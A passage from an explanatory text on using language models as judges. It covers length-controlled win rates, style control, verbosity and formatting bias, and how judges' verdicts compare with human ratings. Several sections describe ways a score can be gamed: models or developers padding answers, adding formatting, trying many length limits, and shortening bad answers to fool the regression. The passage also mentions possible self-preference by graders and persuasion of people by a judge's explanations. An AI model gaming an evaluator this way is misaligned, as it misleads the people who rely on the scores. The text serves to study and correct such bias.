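The model term measures how much better the candidate is than the baseline, like the difference between two strengths in the Bradley–Terry model. In the length term, d is the length of the candidate's answer minus that of the baseline's, and σ is the standard deviation of these differences. The question term allows for the baseline being better at some questions than others. It multiplies the question's difficulty by a measure of how much the candidate's results depend on it.

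The function tanh is 0 when the answers are equally long and levels off at 1 or −1 as the difference in length grows. A second extra page therefore affects the prediction less than the first.

Suppose the model term is 0.2, the length coefficient is 0.6 and the question term is zero. If the candidate's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.6 × tanh(1) = 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46. The log-odds are then 0.2 + 0.46 = 0.66, which means a 66% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0.2 and the chance is 55%.

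| Length of the candidate's answer | Length term | Log-odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation shorter | −0.46 | −0.26 | 44% |
| Same as the baseline's | 0 | 0.20 | 55% |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.46 | 0.66 | 66% |
| Two standard deviations longer | 0.58 | 0.78 | 69% |

To get the length-controlled win rate, the program sets the length term to zero for every question and averages the predicted chances:

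length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(model term + question term)))

The result still behaves like an ordinary win rate, because swapping the candidate and the baseline reverses the sign of every term.

The correction uses verdicts the judge has already given, so it takes almost no extra computation. The program estimates the difficulty of the 805 questions once, from all the models on the leaderboard. It then fits the remaining parameters for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the older models' scores.

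The regression also includes regularisation, a small penalty on large length coefficients. Without it, a developer could shorten a model's bad answers to a few characters and leave the good ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. The penalty makes the regression attribute losses to the model term first.

### What the correction changes

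The correction greatly reduces the effect of asking for short or detailed answers, but doesn't remove it. These are the win rates for four of the models that Dubois and colleagues tested:

| Model and type of win rate | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), raw | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
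| GPT-4 (June 2023), length-controlled | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, length-controlled | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |

In the raw results, Claude 2.1 was level with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 when both answered normally. When Claude was asked for detail, it scored almost nine points higher than GPT-4's normal answers. After the correction, Claude's detailed answers were level with GPT-4's normal ones, and GPT-4 was ahead when both models had the same instruction. GPT-4 Turbo still lost eight points by being concise. Some of that loss may be deserved, since a model that tries to be as brief as possible can leave out something useful.

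Positions on the March 2024 leaderboard also changed. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters per answer, compared with the baseline's 2,049. Its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it gained 20 places. A version of Mistral fine-tuned by the company Snorkel averaged 2,616 characters. Its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and it lost eight places.

Dubois and colleagues compared their regression with two simpler corrections. One calculates separate win rates for questions where the candidate's answer is longer and questions where it is shorter, then averages the two. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Models' scores varied by about 15% between the concise, normal and detailed prompts under both simpler corrections, compared with 10% under the regression and 26% with no correction.

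### Adding formatting

The same method works for any feature that a program can count. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* applied it to human votes on Chatbot Arena under the name "style control". It adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + c₁ × length + c₂ × headers + c₃ × bold text + c₄ × lists

Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values, such as their token counts, divided by the sum of those values. The program then rescales the features so that their coefficients are comparable. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens give a length feature of 20 ÷ 1,020 ≈ 0.02 before rescaling, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 20 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.33. The strengths s_A and s_B then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

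Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so a ranking that controls only for formatting also partly controls for length. When LMSYS controlled for all four features, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

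Li and colleagues then added style control to Arena-Hard-Auto, where GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. They tested it by giving Llama-3.1-70B different instructions about style:

| Instruction to Llama-3.1-70B | Average tokens | Score without style control | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| As much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| As much formatting as possible | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
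| No formatting | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| Be chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |

Asking for detail raised the raw score by nine points, but with style control the detailed version scored slightly below the one with no instruction. Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo also got their highest style-controlled scores with no style instruction. Li and colleagues conclude that developers can't raise a style-controlled score by changing length or formatting, but they tested only four instructions, and a developer could try hundreds.

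The heavily formatted version's raw score was almost the same as the normal version's, but style control lowered it by ten points and the normal version's by less than three. This may reflect a weakness of the method. Style control uses one coefficient per feature for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model. If formatting helps most models, style control also marks down a model that gained nothing from it. Or the extra formatting may have made the answers worse, and the judge's preference for formatting hid the damage. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

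Style control also left large differences for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its raw scores ranged from 61.7 to 80.0 over the five versions, and its controlled scores from 61.5 to 75.5. Across all the models, the correlation between score and answer length fell from 0.364 to 0.193.

### Bias or preference

The main objection to these corrections is that long answers are often better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps makes an answer both longer and more useful. Suppose a model writes out full solutions to hard mathematics problems, and the judge prefers them because they are easier to check. The model wins when its answers are long, so the regression attributes some of those wins to length and lowers the model's score, even though every verdict was right.

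People like long answers too. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) ranks models by votes from users of the company's chat app. A response won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other response and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Controlling for style moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes long answers, from first place to fourth.

Users also tended to prefer responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but acknowledges that a variable missing from the regression could explain the result. The same doubt applies to length. Because these regressions use answers that models happened to write, they can show that long answers win more often but can't show that length made them win.

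Whether to correct for length depends on the purpose of the ranking. A company predicting which chatbot its customers will choose may want the raw win rate, since length can affect their choice too. The corrected rate is more useful to researchers testing whether a training method improved a model, because anyone can get longer answers by adding a sentence to the prompt.

Dubois and colleagues originally left length uncorrected in AlpacaEval because people, like the judge, tended to prefer longer answers. They added the correction because AI systems could exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people. Publishing both the raw and corrected scores takes no extra work and lets readers see how much of a model's score depends on length.

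Judges can also penalise poor style more heavily than factual errors. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) took the answers of a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, the top-scoring model in their Arena-Hard-Auto experiment, and changed them in four ways. GPT-4o-mini then judged each altered set against the usual baseline.

| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
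|---|---|
| Repetitive wording, with no unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Text made as short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

A user who relies on a false fact is usually worse off than one who reads a short answer, so these penalties look badly out of proportion. But the changes were not equally large, because a single false statement leaves the rest of the answer intact, while shortening or sarcasm affects every sentence. GPT-4o-mini, which Feuer and colleagues chose to save money, may also have missed many of the errors.

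The paper reports that judges' ratings for style correlated almost perfectly with their overall scores across models (0.999). This doesn't prove that style determined the scores, because ratings for correctness also correlated strongly (0.881). Ratings for conciseness barely correlated (0.114), so the judges gave models little credit for being brief.

### Where the length correction fails

The regression can estimate the effect of length only if a model's answers vary in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether they do. If all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, none of the verdicts show how the model would do at equal length.

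A model that always writes too much may still get credit for its length. Suppose every one of its answers is at least two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, so that tanh is always between 0.96 and 1. A model term of 0.2 with a length coefficient of 0.6 then predicts nearly the same verdicts as a model term of 0.79 with a length coefficient of zero, but the length-controlled win rate is 55% with the first pair of values and 69% with the second. The penalty on large length coefficients favours the second pair.

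D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this happened to one of their own models. After training, its answers were 1,883 characters longer on average, and its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points. On MixEval-Hard, a test whose questions have known answers, it improved by at most 2.45 points on the June 2024 questions and 5.05 points on the August ones. A model trained by another method improved more on both sets of questions, by up to 7.65 and 5.95 points, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 5.1 points, and its answers grew by 520 characters. The two tests measure different abilities, so the mismatch is only a warning sign. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers to get the missing data.

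Developers can still influence the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama-3-8B trained to obey word limits. Changing only the limits moved the model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%. Some of this change is reasonable, because the strictest limits leave little room for a useful answer. But a developer could try several limits and submit the answers that score best.

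### Judges of 2025 and 2026

Recent studies disagree about whether verbosity bias is still a problem. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for 21 judges on MT-Bench, including models released in early 2026. The highest correlation was about 0.01, so length had almost no linear relationship with the verdicts. They tested only one pairwise template, so the result may not apply to other templates.

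*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of the same judges on two kinds of constructed pairs. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In other pairs, both answers had the same content, but one used headings, lists and bold text and the other was plain prose. An unbiased judge should have called all of them ties. The last two columns show how often the judge chose the longer or formatted answer minus how often it chose the other, on a scale from −1 to 1.

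| Judge | Correlation with length on MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the expanded answer (Soumik) | Preference for the formatted answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

A judge's preferences can therefore have almost no correlation with length on MT-Bench even if the judge clearly prefers expanded answers. MT-Bench answers differ in quality as well as length. Some are long because they are thorough and others because they ramble, so the effects may cancel out. Soumik's pairs isolate length better, but using them this way assumes that the expanded answers were no more useful, and some readers might disagree. Claude's score of −0.12 comes from a difference of only six pairs.

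Soumik also had the judges compare complete answers with truncated copies. All five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. They could recognise an unfinished answer, but three of them also rewarded padding.

Four of the five judges favored formatting more strongly than length, and most favored it more than people did. Two people compared 30 of the pairs and chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other judges between 73% and 97%. With so few pairs, the human figure could be off by more than ten points, but an error of that size would not explain the highest figures.

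These results don't show how later judges behave, but a team can run a similar test on its own judge. Judging 50 padded pairs in both orders takes 100 calls, which would cost about $2 at Arena-Hard-Auto's 2024 price.

### Setting the length in advance

Another approach is to make the answers similar in length before the judge sees them. Zarei and colleagues did this with their news summaries. In the first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a clear winner, although winning summaries were only 13 or 14 words longer on average.

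The researchers asked for summaries a tenth as long as the article, but models often missed the target. GPT-OSS-120b came within 10% of it on 60% of articles, and GLM-4.5-Air on only 7%. So a program counted the words in each draft and sent it back to the model with the count and the target until the length was right. Only 4 of the 800 summaries were still outside the range after 100 attempts.

The longer summary then won 57% of the time, and the average length difference between winners and losers fell to about one word. The judges are unlikely to have rewarded one extra word, so the remaining advantage may come from the content of the slightly longer summaries. But because this method gives every model many chances to meet the limit, the results don't show which model writes a good summary of the right length on its first attempt.

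*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes putting a word limit in the question instead. It argues that many questions have no single right length. A question about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for two sentences on a phone or several pages in a report. The paper added limits to 802 AlpacaEval questions, each set to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. An answer over the limit loses automatically, and the judge compares the rest as usual.

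Adding word limits changed the order of some models. On the ordinary test, GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version had a length-controlled win rate of 55.0% and Llama-3-70B had 34.4%. With word limits, GPT-4 Turbo won 29.2% and Llama won 38.5%, because GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit on 49.3% of questions and Llama on 10.2%. Among answers that met the limit, GPT-4 Turbo still won more often, about 58% of the time compared with 43% for Llama, though it may have met the limit mostly on easier questions.

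A test with word limits measures both the quality of a model's answers and whether the model keeps to the limit. This suits a product with limited space, such as a phone app, where an answer that doesn't fit has failed. But a test with a fixed limit can't measure how well a model chooses the right length for an answer.

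## How the judge's verdicts compare with human evaluation

Much of the case for model judges rests on a 2023 report by Zheng and colleagues that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That comparison depends on how the researchers counted ties, which models they compared and how they measured agreement between people.

### The MT-Bench study

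Six models answered the 80 MT-Bench questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. GPT-4 judged every pair of models. The 58 human evaluators, mostly graduate students, each judged at least 20 randomly chosen questions and cast about 3,000 votes in total. They could skip up to five questions if they weren't confident, which probably raised agreement a little by removing some of the hardest comparisons.

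These results are for the first turn. When ties are included, a verdict that changed with the order of the answers counts as a tie.

| Who is compared | Agreement without ties | Agreement with ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Claude-v1 and a person | 85% | 54% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| A person and the human majority | 90% | 81% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% |

The 85% covers only the 859 of 1,343 votes in which both GPT-4 and the person picked a winner. Claude-v1 reached the same figure, although it had chosen whichever answer came first on 75% of pairs in the swap test. Its inconsistent verdicts counted as ties, so leaving out ties removed them. The figure without ties therefore doesn't measure how often a judge gives a clear verdict.

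GPT-4's lead over the rate at which people agreed with one another was also small. On the second turn, with ties included, GPT-4 was slightly behind, agreeing with people on 66% of votes while people agreed with one another on 67%. GPT-4's results were similar on a sample of 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes, where it agreed with visitors on 87% of votes when ties were excluded and 64% when ties were included.

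### Why agreement between people is a low yardstick

When three people vote A, A and B, a judge that picks A agrees with them more often than they agree with one another. The same thing happens with larger groups. Suppose a share p of people, more than half, prefer answer A and the rest prefer B:

agreement between two people = p² + (1 − p)²

agreement between a person and a judge that picks A = p

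If 80% of people prefer A, two randomly chosen people agree 68% of the time, but a judge that picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time. A judge can therefore have a higher agreement rate than humans have with each other without judging any better than a typical person in the majority.

Zheng and colleagues recognised this problem and calculated a ceiling, the agreement a judge would reach by always siding with the human majority. The ceiling was 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4 was 5 points below the ceiling without ties and 15 points below it with them.

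The ceiling is rather high because each person's vote helps to decide the majority. Comparisons averaged about 1.6 votes each, so the "majority" was often one or two people. With so few votes, it is also hard to test the researchers' conclusion that GPT-4 closely follows the majority. GPT-4 agreed with the majority on 85% of comparisons without ties, no more often than it agreed with individuals.

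### Close models and unequal ones

Excluding ties, GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models with very different ones. The average therefore depends on which models are in the study. If a judge agrees with people on 70% of votes for each of five close pairs of models and 95% for each of ten unequal pairs, the average across pairs is about 87%. Removing the weakest models would lower that average even with the same judge.

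Few developers need a judge to establish that GPT-4 writes better answers than LLaMA-13B. The 70% agreement rate is more relevant for comparing two versions of the same model, and choosing at random would give 50%.

### Agreement on rankings

A judge can disagree with people on many comparisons and still rank the models correctly. Suppose people prefer model A's answers to model B's on 60 of 100 questions. A judge that matches them 75% of the time, with random errors, would give A about 55 wins, so A would still come first. A second judge that matches them 90% of the time, but whose ten errors all favour B, would give each model 50 wins.

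Researchers usually check rankings by their correlation with Chatbot Arena's, where 1 means the same order. These correlations can look very high:

| Test | Arena ranking used for comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 38 models, in its developers' test | 0.98 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 20 strong models, English votes | 0.919 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | The same 20 models, English votes | 0.932 |
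| Arena-Hard-Auto | Votes on hard English prompts | 0.967 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, style-controlled | Votes on hard English prompts, style-controlled | 0.986 |

The first result comes from Dubois and colleagues and the other four from Li and colleagues. The 38 models probably covered a wider range of ability, and a ranking is easier to get right when some models are far better than others, so AlpacaEval's lower score in the second test doesn't mean it got worse.

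Arena-Hard-Auto's often-quoted 98.6% comes from the most favourable of its three comparisons with human votes. Part of the rise from 93.2% comes from using votes on hard prompts, which resemble the test's own questions, and the rest comes from correcting both rankings for length and formatting. The 98.6% is a fair measure of how similarly the judge and people rank models once style is set aside, but the 93.2% is more useful to a company that wants to predict its customers' raw votes.

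Two rankings can correlate highly and still disagree on many pairs of models. Without style control on either side, a second correlation measure is 0.80, which implies that Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena rank about 19 of the 190 pairs in opposite orders. With style control on both sides, the number falls to about six.

Correlation also ignores whether a test separates the models with confidence. Li and colleagues therefore give a test one point for each pair of models that it and Chatbot Arena both separate confidently in the same order, minus one if the orders conflict, and zero if either ranking doesn't separate the pair confidently. MT-Bench had a rank correlation of 0.899 with Chatbot Arena, but its average score was only 0.266, compared with 0.909 for Arena-Hard-Auto.

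All of these results depend on the judge. With the same questions and models, Arena-Hard-Auto's correlation was 0.952 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, 0.770 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.705 with Llama-3-70B. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2026 test of baselines, described earlier, the average correlation was 0.480. That test used different models, different questions and a different judge, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the high correlations of 2024 don't carry over to every new test.

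### Creative writing

Judges agree with people less often on stories than on MT-Bench. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 2,480 pairs of stories with human preferences drawn from Reddit. The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the human choice on 73% of pairs. Models trained on about 44,000 similar pairs reached 78%, perhaps partly because they had learned that community's tastes.

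In a much smaller test, *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with those of human reviewers on 30 pairs of texts. The judge agreed with the reviewers on which text followed the instructions better in 63.3% of pairs, but on which was better written in only 40.0%. Random guessing with ties allowed would agree in about a third. The judge was more consistent between the two answer orders on quality (83.3%) than on instructions (76.7%), so position bias doesn't explain the lower agreement on quality. Each pair had only one reviewer, so the test can't show how often two people would have agreed with each other.

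In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), people and one open-source judge rated 200 short stories individually, rather than in pairs, on creativity and ten related qualities. Reddit users wrote half of the stories, and five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the rest. People rated the two groups almost equally for creativity, at 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the models'. The judge gave every model-written story a perfect 5 for creativity, so its creativity scores couldn't rank those stories.

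Among the human-written stories, the judge's scores had a rank correlation with people's scores of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. These results come from a single judge. Comparing stories in pairs would have avoided the identical top scores, but it might not have removed the judge's preference for model-written stories.

People often disagree about writing too. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), readers with a graduate degree in creative writing agreed moderately when picking the better of two excerpts, with a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For lay readers, the kappa was only 0.08 to 0.26. In *RAVEL* (2026), 36 people with training in writing or other subjects were hired to score texts by language models, and their kappa was 0.71. How much people agree about creative work therefore depends heavily on who they are and what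 they have to decide.

Some tests use only pairs with a clear human preference. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 263 pairs of creative texts rated by 11 professional evaluators. A pair qualified only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. This selection makes the labels more reliable, but a judge would probably be less accurate on ordinary pairs.

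### Summaries

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowd workers had already rated. Two open-weight judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, scored each summary on four criteria. The table shows the judges' agreement with the experts on a test set of 320 summaries. A negative figure means that a judge's scores and the experts' scores disagree more than they would by chance.

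| Criterion | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | −0.11 |

On coherence and consistency, the judges agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another. The fluency results may partly reflect the prompt, which told the judges to look for formatting problems. All the summaries were in lowercase, so the judges may have marked them all down. Human crowd workers did about as badly on fluency, at −0.39, so the poor results are not unique to language models.

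Haldar and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' ratings from the judges' internal activity. For fluency, the classifier's agreement with the experts was 0.56 using Gemma's activity and 0.60 using Qwen's. The judges' activity therefore held information about fluency that their scores didn't convey. Part of the improvement may come from the classifier learning where the experts' scores fell on the scale, which wouldn't matter in pairwise comparison.

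The 16 systems that wrote these summaries are older than today's language models and made more surface errors. Modern summaries are probably harder for both people and judge models to tell apart.

### Conversation and emotional support

A friendly reply can feel helpful and still encourage a harmful belief. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who had written about their problems on Reddit. Two clinically trained annotators rated 60 replies on how much each one comforted the writer, offered a new perspective or endorsed the writer's view of events. Two judge models and 94 lay adults rated replies from the same set.

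| Who is compared | Comfort | New perspective | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two trained annotators | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max and the annotators' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and the annotators' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Average lay rating and the annotators' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Two lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The models matched the trained annotators better than lay people did. On endorsement, they also agreed with the annotators' average more than the annotators agreed with each other. This doesn't make them better than the annotators, because averaging removes some of each person's variation and makes the result easier to match, as it did with the three voters.

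Lay raters missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both annotators had marked. They also found GPT-5.6's replies about equally helpful whether it played a friend, played a therapist or used no persona, although it endorsed the writer's view more often as a friend. A judge that perfectly predicted lay preferences would therefore have missed this difference in endorsement.

*MindTailor* (2026) compared emotional-support replies in pairs and used the 2023 figures for human agreement, 63% and 81%, as its reference point. Those figures come from graduate students comparing answers to MT-Bench questions, so they are weak evidence of how often people agree about emotional-support replies.

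### Factual explanations

A judge's agreement with a person is least informative when neither knows the facts. In the Federal Reserve example, both could have missed the mistake about interest rates, and their matching verdicts would have counted as agreement.

The closest evidence here is the consistency scores in Haldar and colleagues' experiment, which measure whether a summary contradicts its source. Judges seem to do this moderately well, with scores of 0.64 and 0.53. But those judges were given the article, while a judge reading an explanation of tides or inflation usually has only its own knowledge. GPT-4o's knowledge was often not enough on JudgeBench's hard questions.

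Experts can disagree about correctness too. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* cites a study in which 109 mathematicians read the same proof and were split on whether it was valid.

### Professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document or a sales forecast. Experts from each occupation compared the models' work with work by another professional. OpenAI also built an automatic grader on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons for a public set of 220 tasks, but it couldn't grade 12 of them reliably.

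The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. These percentages include half credit when one evaluator chose a winner and the other called a tie:

agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|, where a win is 1, a tie is ½ and a loss is 0

Under this rule, a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The grader's margin over that baseline was about three quarters of the experts' margin, which is less impressive than the five-point gap between their scores suggests.

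The automatic grader agreed less with human experts on work by capable OpenAI models. The researchers suggest this could be self-preference, but strong models' work is also harder to distinguish from a professional's. The researchers still recommend human experts for grading and don't consider the automatic grader a full substitute.

*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports a similar level of agreement. When comparing research proposals, its judges matched two human annotators on 76.7% of choices about likely impact and about 72% of choices about originality, excluding ties. The paper treats this as enough to use the judges as scalable proxies for people. Each figure is based on about 60 choices, so either could be off by more than ten percentage points.

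### Languages other than English

Most of these comparisons with people used English. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and six other judges on professionally translated exam questions in 15 languages, including English. The judges had to pick the correct answer from two options. On average, they did best in European languages, worse in Asian ones and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where two judges were close to guessing. The gaps between languages tended to be smaller in mathematics and engineering than in subjects such as psychology and business.

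When the question was in English, most judges favoured an English answer over one in another language. A judge may therefore reward a multilingual assistant for answering in the wrong language.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five judges assess answers one at a time, using five datasets that together covered 25 languages. Each dataset had the same content in several languages. All the answers were correct, so an ideal judge would have accepted them all. The judges' consistency across languages averaged about 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

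That figure understates the judges' consistency. GPT-3.5 had a consistency of only 0.14 on one set of questions, yet it accepted 97.7% of the answers, so its verdicts in any two languages must have matched at least 95% of the time on average. The measure gives low values when nearly all verdicts are the same, because it discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is then high.

Unlike the other two studies, *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) compared judges with people. Its two human annotators agreed closely on Persian literary texts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched their average scores better than GPT-4o did. This is a reason to choose a judge separately for each language.

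Human readers can also rank models differently when judging text in the same language. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers of Korean essays each gave four models higher average scores than the students. But one reader placed Solar above Llama 3.1, and the other two placed it below. The readers agreed on the large gap between models and students but not on smaller gaps between models, which is similar to how GPT-4 and people agreed on large differences but not smaller ones on MT-Bench.

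### How reliable are human evaluators?

Low agreement with people can be the judge's fault or the people's. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* collects figures for how far people agree with one another on various tasks:

| Task | Who judged | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying unreliable narrators | Experts, 817 texts | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| Rating suspense | Five raters, 200 stories | 0.52 to 0.57 |
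| Rating how funny jokes are | Seven joke writers, 80 texts | 0.40 |
| Detecting sarcasm | Three readers per tweet | 0.36 to 0.39 |
| Reviewing manuscripts | Reviewers in 48 studies | 0.17 |

These figures use different statistics, so small differences between them mean little. But a judge whose agreement with individual reviewers is 0.17 may be doing as well as another reviewer would, while 0.17 for unreliable narrators would be a clear failure.

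Expertise helps human raters on some tasks. The crowd workers who rated the news summaries gave each summary almost the same score on all four criteria, whereas the experts distinguished between the criteria. If a model judge matched the crowd, its scores would reflect a general impression of each summary, a fault that Feuer and colleagues found in model judges.

Haste is another possible cause of disagreement. The MT-Bench evaluators spent under two minutes on each question, and visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote as fast as they like. But more time doesn't remove all disagreement. GDPval's experts took more than an hour per comparison and still agreed only 70.8% of the time, even with half credit for ties.

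Style influences experts as well as the public. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files, but experts might still have recognised some models by their writing, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. An expert's overall preference, like a judge's, combines these qualities.

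Some disagreement would remain even among careful experts with plenty of time. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) argues that experts' disagreement about creative work is a feature of the task rather than noise in the data. Collecting more votes reduces noise but can't resolve a difference in taste. If 60% of readers prefer plain prose and 40% prefer ornate prose, a judge that gives everyone the same verdict can agree with at most 60% of them.

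### Correction or persuasion?

When a human evaluator on MT-Bench disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's explanation. The evaluators called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

Some of the people who changed their votes had probably made a mistake the first time. One question asked for headlines about bio-energy that dealt carefully with the ethical dilemmas, and GPT-4 wrote that one assistant's headlines didn't mention ethics, which anyone can confirm by rereading the answers. If many of the changed votes were like this one, the original votes understate GPT-4's accuracy.

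But people may also have changed their votes because GPT-4's explanation sounded confident. They saw its argument only when it disagreed with them, and they saw no equally fluent argument for their own choice. GPT-4 could also plausibly explain either of two opposite verdicts, as it did with the answers about business etiquette in Japan. A fairer test would show some people an argument for the answer GPT-4 had rejected and count how many changed their votes. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 34% came from people correcting mistakes and how much came from persuasion.

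### Can judges replace human ratings?

Supporters of model judges point out that human ratings are expensive and often inconsistent. GDPval's main results used nine human comparisons per task for each model. Each comparison took more than an hour, so grading one model on 220 tasks took about 2,000 hours of expert time. Few teams could afford this for every new version. Chi and colleagues' results also suggest that a strong model can be a better substitute for trained annotators than a group of lay people. Replacing most of the ratings from hurried lay raters with a model's may therefore make an evaluation better and cheaper.

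Opponents reply that a judge's agreement with people on one task doesn't show that it judges well on another. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tested models on marketing ideas, found that judges' rankings typically correlated at 0.35 or less with those of human panels. Changing the judge often changed the order of the models. The paper concludes that judges should not be used to select or rank models for this work and must not replace expert review. Tutone and colleagues add that training models on judges' preferences could reinforce the judges' biases and make writing more uniform.

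If a judge's errors are random, they tend to cancel out over many comparisons, so a judge that often disagrees with people can still produce a useful ranking. A consistent preference for model-written stories or English answers doesn't cancel out, and adding judges that share it won't reveal it. The evidence favours opponents of model judges on creative quality and in languages that models handle poorly. Their case is weaker for narrower questions, such as whether a reply endorses the user's view, where judges have matched trained annotators fairly well.

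Even there, researchers needed human ratings to establish that the judges were good enough. In Chi and colleagues' study, the trained annotators rated 60 replies, and the two models rated 8,930.

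## Testing a judge on human labels and correcting its scores

Published agreement rates come from other people's questions, candidates and templates, so a team needs to test its judge against human labels on its own comparisons. Those labels can also be used to correct the judge's win rates, within limits.

### Collecting the labels

The comparisons used to test a judge should be a random sample of those it will decide in use, with the same kinds of question and candidates about as close in quality. For example, a team comparing two versions of a legal drafting assistant should test the judge on drafts from similar versions, because pairs of unequal quality inflate the judge's agreement with human labels.

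At least three people label each comparison separately, without seeing the models' names or the judge's verdict. Seeing the verdict could sway them, as GPT-4's explanations may have swayed some MT-Bench evaluators. The team decides in advance what to do if three people choose three different options, such as asking a fourth person.

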